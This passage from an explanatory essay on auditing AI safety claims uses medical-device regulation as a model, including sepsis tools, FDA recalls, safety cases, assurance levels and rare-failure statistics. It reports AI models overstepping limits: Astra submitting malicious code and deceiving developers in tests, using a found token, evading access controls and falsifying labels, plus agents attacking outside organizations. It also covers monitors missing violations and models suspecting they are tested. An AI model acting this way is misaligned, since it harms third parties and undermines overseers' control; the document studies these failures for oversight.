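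Epic, the developer, had reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. This measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so a coin toss would score 50%.

Without accusing Epic of miscalculating, Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, but hospitals wanted it to recognize sepsis before doctors did. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after treatment had begun. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive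 power* that Epic disputed the findings. But a hospital that had read only "76% to 83%" could not have known that those figures didn't measure how well the model recognized sepsis before doctors did.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and tunes it on each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The area under the curve was between 82% and 92%, roughly in line with the 83% to 86% Epic had reported. The old version scored 65% to 84% in the same systems. The improvement came after several outside studies had found that the first version performed poorly.

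False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. The score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so a model that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of the total.

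Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives. They report that more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Publishing a bad result does not remove a product from use unless somebody has the authority to remove it.

The FDA often lacks that authority over software that advises clinicians. Congress excluded some of this software from device regulation if it meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. In 2022 the FDA said that software producing a risk score for a condition should generally count as a device, but it relaxed that position in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the agency now intends not to enforce its requirements for some risk scores, such as one for heart attacks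 and similar events, but remains concerned about time-critical recommendations. Sepsis alerts almost certainly fall into that category.

### Do devices with better evidence fail less often?

Three studies have examined AI devices that did go through FDA review. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43, of which only 13 had a reported clinical study. In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a withdrawal from sale.

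Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024. They counted 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

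*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how long each of the same 903 devices lasted before a recall.

| Clinical study in public documents | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

On these raw numbers, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled. But products that combine software with hardware had far more recalls than software alone, and other differences between devices mattered too. The gap shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for these differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problem, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. They estimated that missing information raised the recall rate by 39%, but the plausible range ran from a 16%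 reduction to a 252% increase.

Both recall analyses suggest that clinical testing makes a difference, as one would expect, but they don't establish that a clinical study would have prevented any particular recall. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a manufacturer that monitors its product closely will find more faults to correct. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push for early launches, but large companies may also have more customers to report problems.

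### What an auditor missed at a breast implant factory

A notified body can follow its procedures and still miss a fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

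PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the rules then required the notified body to audit the manufacturer's quality system and, because breast implants were in class III, to examine the design as well. The design was fine on paper, but the implants PIP was making didn't match it. TÜV's French subsidiary said that it had checked the records of raw materials, but it did not notice that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

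TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. French courts did convict PIP managers of defrauding TÜV. The company's defense is reasonable under the old rules, but it also means that those rules protected patients much less than a certificate appeared to.

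The courts partly agreed with TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had sued TÜV for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. It left compensation to national law. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a ruling in TÜV's favor, reasoning that an auditor that claimed to have checked the purchase records should have investigated further. The Paris Court of Appeal reheard the case in 2021 and found TÜV negligent, but it dismissed the claims of women who had received their implants before September 2006, a point that TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) emphasizes.

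The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 turned several of these optional checks into duties. Notified bodies must audit a manufacturer at least once a year, visit unannounced at least once every five years, and test samples of the product. For class III devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made, the comparison that would have exposed PIP. Manufacturers must also have a named person responsible for regulatory compliance.

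Someone assessing an AI developer could similarly compare the computing time the company paid for with the training runs it disclosed. The general method is to check what a company says against a record that would be hard to falsify consistently.

### Approving future changes in advance

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new FDA submission. This rule suits pacemakers better than software that improves with more data. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the device law to let the FDA authorize a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. According to an FDA webinar, changes consistent with an authorized plan need no further application, and the provision covers every type of device.

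The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test each one, and how each change affects risk. For the stroke software, the company might propose to retrain the network on images from a new brand of scanner, and would specify the training data, the test scans and the minimum detection rate. If a retrained version reaches that rate, the company can release it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a change that is outside the plan or fails its criteria needs a new submission. The statute is in force. The FDA's interpretation of it for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final but not legally binding. Plans are optional, and Bayesian's sepsis tool has none, according to its FDA entry.

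Such a plan might cover a narrow device whose model changes every week, but the testing would be demanding. To estimate a detection rate of about 90% to within three percentage points, the company needs scans from roughly 385 stroke patients. A fresh set each week would take about 20,000 patients a year. If the company reused one set, it would tend to pick versions that happened to do well on those scans. Monthly or quarterly updates would be easier to test, and few hospitals would lose much by waiting.

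A plan seems much harder to apply to a frontier model, because retraining can change any part of the model's behavior. A plan could still cover the hospital supplier's own part of the product if the underlying model stayed fixed, but the model's developer would have to keep that version available for long enough.

### Can a regulator approve a model that has no single purpose?

Device regulation depends on intended use, and a general-purpose model has no specific intended use. The same model may draft emails, write software and answer questions about chest pain. Nobody can list its hazardous situations or choose representative patients to test it on without knowing where people will use it. A demand to approve such a model "like a medical device" is therefore incomplete without a specified use.

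The usual reply is that regulators can approve a specific deployment, as they already do for products built on other general-purpose components. A heart monitor may run on a commercial operating system that the FDA never approved as a medical product, and the monitor's manufacturer has to show that the combination is safe. The supplier of the hospital agent could likewise seek approval for updating medication doses from clinic letters, in named types of hospital, with a fixed model version and a pharmacist reviewing doubtful edits. A language model is less predictable than an operating system, but the supplier can restrict what the agent may change and test it on letters from those hospitals. I think this answers the objection for products like the agent, where a company picks a task and sells a system to do it.

 

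That leaves out uses nobody has sought approval for. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that whether software counts as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker claims. A company that sells a general assistant and makes no medical claims may therefore stay outside the system, even if millions of people ask the assistant about their symptoms. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the FDA's January 2026 guidance does not directly address medical chatbots. That month, the FDA's commissioner said the agency was developing a new regulatory framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026).

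People also use devices for unapproved purposes. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, a category that includes using a device in ways its manufacturer did not expect. Unapproved use is easier with a chat window that accepts any request than with a scanner.

Approving deployments one at a time can also miss a shared fault. If 300 hospital products depend on the same model, one flawed update could affect all of them on the same day, including products that hospitals use as backups for one another. Each supplier's risk analysis might be sound for its own product and still omit this common-cause failure.

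Some dangers arise before there is a deployment to approve. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test, with no customer and no intended use in the medical-device sense. An assessor would have to examine both the model and how the developer handles it to find such dangers in time.

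## What would an independent check of an AI safety claim consist of, step by step?

Suppose the supplier of the hospital agent tells its customers, "This agent stays within the systems it was authorized to use." This matters to hospitals because an agent that cannot finish a task by permitted means may look for others, and a hospital network also contains pharmacy orders, staff records and other patients' files. An assessor would begin with the wording of the claim, because the supplier could defend almost any behavior as consistent with it.

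### Making the claim testable

The claim doesn't specify which systems the agent may use, who decides that, or whether a failed attempt to enter another system counts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned how much such details matter in July 2026, when it gave several models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions said which networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. AISI also left the live internet connected so that the agents could download tools.

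In 10 of AISI's 122 runs of the exercise, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but most of the internet was on neither list.

For the hospital agent, a testable version of the claim might be:

> In hospitals with the standard installation, release 4 of the agent tries to reach a system other than the letter inbox and the medication record in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, and no attempt succeeds.

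At 2,000 edits a day, this allows about one failed attempt every five days. The supplier also has to describe the setting in which the claim holds:

- The system is one exact version of the underlying model, together with its instructions and filters.
- Its tools let it read a letter, look up a patient and change a dose.
- Its users are ward pharmacists, who cannot extend its permissions. Only the hospital's system administrator can do that, in writing.
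- The conditions include bad days, when the network drops, a record is missing, or a letter contains text that tries to give the agent orders.

The assessor may think one attempt in 10,000 tasks is too many, and it is better to argue about that before anyone has seen the results.

### Building the safety case

Next, the supplier writes a safety case explaining why it believes the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments with a history in safety-critical industries. The supplier needs to make this argument because test results alone don't show why the tests bear on the claim.

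A safety case starts with the claim and divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true. The supplier gives evidence for each one and states its assumptions, which are the things that must hold for the evidence to count. It should also include counter-evidence, meaning anything it knows of that points the other way. A short case for the hospital agent, with invented figures, might look like this:

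| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to leave its two systems | Two attempts in 80,000 simulated tasks | The agent behaves on the wards as it did in the simulation | Other agents have left their permitted scope in outside tests |
| Access controls block every attempt | The agent's login opens only the two systems, and hired testers who used it got no further | Nobody gives the login more permissions | Some models have broken into well-defended test networks |
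| If the controls fail, staff stop the agent within ten minutes | Staff met the limit in 19 of 20 unannounced drills | The log records every action, and someone on duty sees the alert | In the other drill, the alert went to a pharmacist who was on leave |

The third row is a backup in case the second turns out to be false. An assessor should ask whether one event could defeat both. If the agent obtained an administrator's password, it might be able to give itself more permissions and delete the log entries that would have alerted staff. That would be a common-cause failure, like a shared fault that disables two channels on an aircraft. The supplier could reduce the risk by keeping the log on a separate machine that can't be accessed with any hospital password.

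A supplier might prefer a simpler argument, that the model can't break into another system, so it doesn't matter whether it tries. In November 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about hacking. The argument no longer works for the most capable models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. The newer model's median cost was $168.

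AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network, so the test doesn't show that either model could take over a real hospital's systems. But a supplier whose agent is built on such a model can't assume that the agent would fail if it tried, so the safety case has to rest on what the agent tries to do and on the controls that contain it.

Safety cases can also apply before a product exists. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and AISI's definition covers training too. A safety case that OpenAI wrote only for a public release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

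OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter internal controls adopted after that attack. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new safeguards. It also required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before wider use inside the company. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

### Obtaining access and confirming the version

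The assessor then asks for whatever is needed to find flaws in the safety case. *Black-box* access lets an assessor send requests to a model and see its responses. *Gray-box* access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and *white-box* access gives a full view, including the numerical weights.

Black-box access could be enough to test the first row of the hospital case if the assessor can also read the model's written reasoning and switch off its filters. A filter that blocks bad actions also hides what the model would do if the filter failed. To test the second row, the assessor needs the permission settings and a realistic copy of the hospital's network, and to test the third, time with the staff.

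Brundage and colleagues want assessors to work in secure environments that the company cannot observe, so that it cannot tune its model to the tests. They also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

The time an evaluator has with a model also limits what it can check. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, with high-volume access on only two of them. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of a simulated research task. Apollo cautioned that because the test was so short and the model often suspected it was being tested, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

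The assessor also has to confirm that the hospital is running the version being tested. Version numbers help, but the assessor has to trust the supplier to report them accurately. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures. The assessor could send the same prompts many times to the test model and the live one, then compare the patterns in their answers. If the patterns differ, the models are probably different. Even if the patterns match, the instructions, tools and permissions might differ, so the assessor should compare those settings directly on the hospital's installation.

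### Repeating the developer's tests

Next, the assessor reruns a random sample of the supplier's 80,000 simulated tasks. Suppose the supplier reported two attempts in the full set and the assessor finds five in a sample of 4,000. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the two sides either counted differently or tested different versions.

The assessor should also read some of the transcripts that the supplier's software marked as clean. OpenAI's system card illustrates why. OpenAI took 54,218 real internal coding tasks and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

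Some of Astra's flagged responses would contradict the hospital supplier's claim. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and, without asking, used it to read messages as that service. In another, Astra got around an application's access controls after being denied access through the normal route.

The change from Sol to Astra in these figures is encouraging, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the failures. But both counts depend on the monitor. An outside assessor would want to inspect all 34 flagged responses, along with a random sample of the other 54,184 to estimate how many violations the monitor missed.

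Even a perfect repetition of the developer's tests can only confirm results for situations the developer thought of, so an assessor has to invent some new situations.

### What new tests found about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra largely stayed within its authorized scope. The security company Socket's post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra. The system card also describes Astra as better at staying in scope.

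AISI tested nearly the same claim before the release and got a very different result. It wanted to see whether Astra would attack outsiders' software to solve a difficult security exercise. In the simulated exercises, earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the responses of the simulated computers and websites, so Astra could not reach any real system.

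According to the system card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, the figure fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The attacks included submitting malicious code to open-source projects and using fake identities to deceive developers.

In a group of runs especially likely to produce violations, Astra considered the scope in its written reasoning every time, so it did not simply overlook the boundary. It often tried to ask for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), even in some cases where it had recognized them as automated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the automated reply told Astra to use its best judgment, which Astra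 sometimes took as approval. The hospital claim therefore has to specify who can extend the agent's permissions.

On September 28, AISI published a comparison of Astra with older models. Help Net Security reports that Astra's rate of completed attacks on the software supply chain was 29.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 completed no attacks. It is unclear why Astra's rate is more than twice the 12% in the system card, so combining the two figures would be unwise.

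Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's test and much worse in AISI's. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained Astra in situations more like its own test than AISI's. Another is that AISI's comparison counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model might have had a lower rate partly because it failed more often. Either way, a hospital that had seen only the 0% would have been too confident in the model.

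AISI's results also have limits. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, so the rates describe the model without one of its main safeguards. The scenario was also designed to tempt the model, so the 12% attack rate does not apply to ordinary tasks. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI did not yet know how much this affected the model's behavior.

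OpenAI still released Astra on September 3 and included AISI's findings in the system card. Six days later it expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. The most practical lesson for a hospital is that explicit instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30 but didn't bring it to zero. AISI thought isolation and monitoring may also be necessary, though both could become less reliable as models improve.

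Other outside checks have found faults that a developer could repair directly. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A tester who had assessed the software and the AI separately would probably have dismissed the flaws. OpenAI presents the work as an example of outside testing that improved security.

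### Examining records and interviewing staff

Besides testing the agent in situations they create, the assessor can use records to check what it did on the wards. The hospital's network keeps a log of logins separate from the supplier's, and the assessor can compare the two for a few randomly chosen days. If an entry appears in the hospital's log but not in the supplier's, the supplier's monitoring has a gap.

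The assessor would also ask for the history of the agent's permissions. Suppose an engineer gave the agent access to the laboratory system for one afternoon to fix a fault, and nobody revoked the access afterwards. The safety case assumes that this doesn't happen, and no simulation would reveal that it had.

Interviews help the assessor decide which records to request. For example, the supplier's policy may require two people to approve any new permission, but a support engineer may explain that on weekends one person gives both approvals. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing staff in several departments to learn how they make decisions in practice, and comparing their answers with release checklists and records of decisions.

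### How an accurate audit can still mislead

Every finding so far could be correct and still mislead the hospital. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which someone examines one part of a company or system and treats the result as true of the whole. They identify four ways it can happen.

The first is *portfolio blindness*. Developers run many models, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor might show that the public product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only employees use. The hospital's supplier might submit its standard agent for testing while its support team uses another version, with administrator rights, to fix customers' problems remotely.

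*Configuration drift* occurs when a system changes after its audit. The supplier may add a tool, relax a filter or rewrite the instructions without changing the model. AISI's two versions of the Astra test show how much difference a change in instructions can make.

Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call *non-compositional safety*. The hospital agent might have no access to the pharmacy's ordering system but be able to message a second agent that has access, and each agent would pass its own test. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low.

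The last error is *boundary mismatch*. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights on a poorly defended internal system. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

Their remedy is to audit the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. That makes sense for a frontier developer, whose internal models can do damage without ever reaching a customer, but it would be excessive for every hospital product. A narrow audit of the agent is still useful as long as the report clearly states the audit's limits and someone else has examined the underlying model.

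### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. An auditor at a higher level takes less on trust. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off, and some private documents | Private tests, limited attacks on safeguards, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment |
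| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, safety cases, decision records, samples of logs | Repeating some company tests, extensive attacks, matching the tested model to the live one, wider interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed records of computing use, all relevant staff | Continuous monitoring and review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or compromised hardware |
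| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company and short-notice inspections | Several independent audit teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor could tell the hospital, "In three weeks of testing, we found no attempt to leave the permitted systems." An AAL-2 auditor could add that the supplier's own tests gave the same results when repeated and that the live agent matched the one in the tests. Neither could rule out that the supplier was hiding a second version.

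In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026, if companies invested in standard methods and in ways to protect their secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates and described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

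Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Even the lowest figure could be too much for a small hospital supplier, but it is tiny for a frontier developer. Hundreds of suppliers could rely on one audit of the model they share.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues cite this review as an early example of AAL-1. Reviewing a developer's risk report is a sensible start, because the developer has already set out an argument that outsiders can challenge. But an auditor at this level accepts most of the company's factual statements, so METR's review cannot provide the confidence that an aircraft regulator seeks. Three of the proposal's listed contributors work at METR,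 and others work at organizations that might carry out such audits, so some caution is warranted about how highly they rate existing work.

Apollo spent three days with Astra in 2026, well short of even the AAL-1 duration. It ran a specific set of tests and didn't present its work as an audit, but readers who see an outside organization's name in a system card could easily assume it did much more.

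### Reporting the result

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, its level of assurance, and the auditor's conclusions and reasoning. It should also list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. The company can correct factual errors in a draft. If it disputes a judgment, the record should show the objection and how the auditor dealt with it.

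For the hospital agent, the main finding might read:

> Over ten weeks we tested release 4 with the standard installation. In 50,000 new simulated tasks, we found one attempt to reach another system, and the access controls blocked it. We confirmed that three hospitals run the version we tested. We did not examine the supplier's remote support tools, and we relied on its statement that no other version is in use.

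The last sentence is probably the most useful one for a hospital, since it identifies the next questions to ask the supplier.

AISI's report on the hardened network is a good example of this candor. According to Help Net Security, AISI disclosed that a mistake in its network settings had given the models a better starting position than it intended, that it had turned off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and that the network was unlike those of most real organizations. These disclosures make the headline result less dramatic and let readers judge it properly.

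### Deciding when the finding lapses

An audit report should also state what would invalidate its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes materially, the certification should be flagged or downgraded until someone reviews it.

They would match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors could examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review a training run or a new release when it happens, and monitor live behavior automatically all the time. For the hospital agent, the assessor and supplier might agree on these rules:

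| Event | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool or a permission | It lapses immediately |
| The supplier changes the underlying model | It lapses until the assessor has repeated the main tests |
| The supplier edits the agent's instructions | It stands if the new version passes a fixed set of tests first |
| An attempt to enter another system succeeds | It lapses, and the supplier informs every customer |
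| Someone finds the same model leaving its scope elsewhere | The assessor reviews it within a week |
| Six months pass | It expires |

It is hard to decide how large a change must be to cancel the finding. If every edit cancels it, the supplier will either stop fixing small faults or stop taking the finding seriously. But the supplier could gradually turn the agent into a different product and keep the finding if only a new model cancels it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new review of an AI system.

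The fifth rule applies when nothing at the hospital has changed. Suppose an assessor had cleared an agent built on Astra in the first week of September 2026, relying partly on OpenAI's 0% figure. AISI's comparison at the end of the month would have been a reason to reopen the finding, even though the agent's software and permissions were the same.

The hospital must also decide in advance what to do when a finding lapses. It could let the agent keep suggesting doses while a pharmacist enters them by hand. Without such a plan, the ward may keep using the agent the same way, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model.

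## How much can tests prove about an AI system?

The assessor of the hospital agent ran 50,000 simulated tasks and saw one attempt to reach another system. The supplier had claimed fewer than one attempt in 10,000 tasks. The result looks much better than the claim, but an agent that makes such attempts more often could also do this well by luck. The assessor therefore has to work out the highest rate of attempts that could plausibly produce this result.

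### The rule of three

The calculation is easiest when a test finds no failures at all. Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p, and one task has no effect on the next. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that a clean test does not rule out is therefore the one for which:

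(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, known as the *rule of three*.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate, for an agent that does a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
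| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | One about every three years |

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, which shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 700. The true rate may be far lower, so if two models both pass such a test, one could still be a hundred times safer than the other.

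Each failure raises the bound, to about 4.7/n after one and about 6.3/n after two. The assessor's result therefore supports a rate below about one in 10,500, and the supplier's two attempts in 80,000 tasks support a rate below about one in 12,700. Both results narrowly meet the claim.

The supplier also claimed that no attempt succeeds, but the evidence for this is very weak. The two tests produced only three attempts in total, and the access controls blocked all three. Controls that let through 63% of attempts would still have a 5% chance of doing that. To learn anything useful about the controls, the assessor has to attack them deliberately thousands of times.

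### What testing could not show about aircraft and cars

Engineers worked through this problem decades ago because of aviation's one-in-a-billion target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and it understates the testing needed because one failure gives only a rough estimate of that rate.

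Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 16 days. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a clean test. They also assumed a constant failure rate and a test that resembles real use. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is:

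t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of testing without one.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each repair usually improves the software less than the one before. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, raising the average time between failures less than fourfold took almost twelve times as much testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

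The best-known version of the argument is about driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

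Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure a rate like the human one to within 20%. But a few million miles would be enough to bound the rate of injuries, which are far more common than deaths. People who cite the 275 million miles sometimes forget that testing works well for common harms.

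In a mailing-list discussion, Strigini considers the driving calculation correct, provided that the car and the way people use it stay the same and that the miles driven are the only evidence of safety (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

### Can AI developers just run more tests?

A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so time is less of an obstacle than for aircraft. If each simulated task takes a minute, 10,000 copies could finish 3 billion tasks in about seven months. At one cent per task, the tests would cost $30 million, which a frontier developer could afford.

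Someone still has to build realistic tasks and decide whether each of the 3 billion runs was a failure. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but said that the main doubts then move to the test equipment and the method of judging results. If an automated monitor overlooks one type of failure entirely, 3 billion clean results provide no evidence about that type. Driverless car companies have the same difficulty. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), but the value of those miles as evidence depends on how accurate the simulator is.

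Researchers are also looking for ways to measure rare failures with fewer runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from a version of the model that researchers have altered to fail more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the real model has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a particular harmful response, and the altered model has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Researchers would see that response about once in every thousand runs of the altered model, and would count each occurrence as a millionth of a failure.

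ALE also measures how often a failure occurs where it is common and uses that to estimate how often it occurs where it is rare. These methods could save a great deal of testing, but ALE only estimates the rate of a failure the tester has already specified, at a given prompt. A hospital also needs to know about failures nobody has thought of.

### Where the arithmetic breaks for AI

The rule of three assumes that each trial is independent. The supplier may have created its 80,000 tasks by varying the names and doses in 300 letters. If the agent's success depends mostly on the layout of the letter, the test is closer to 300 independent trials, and even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

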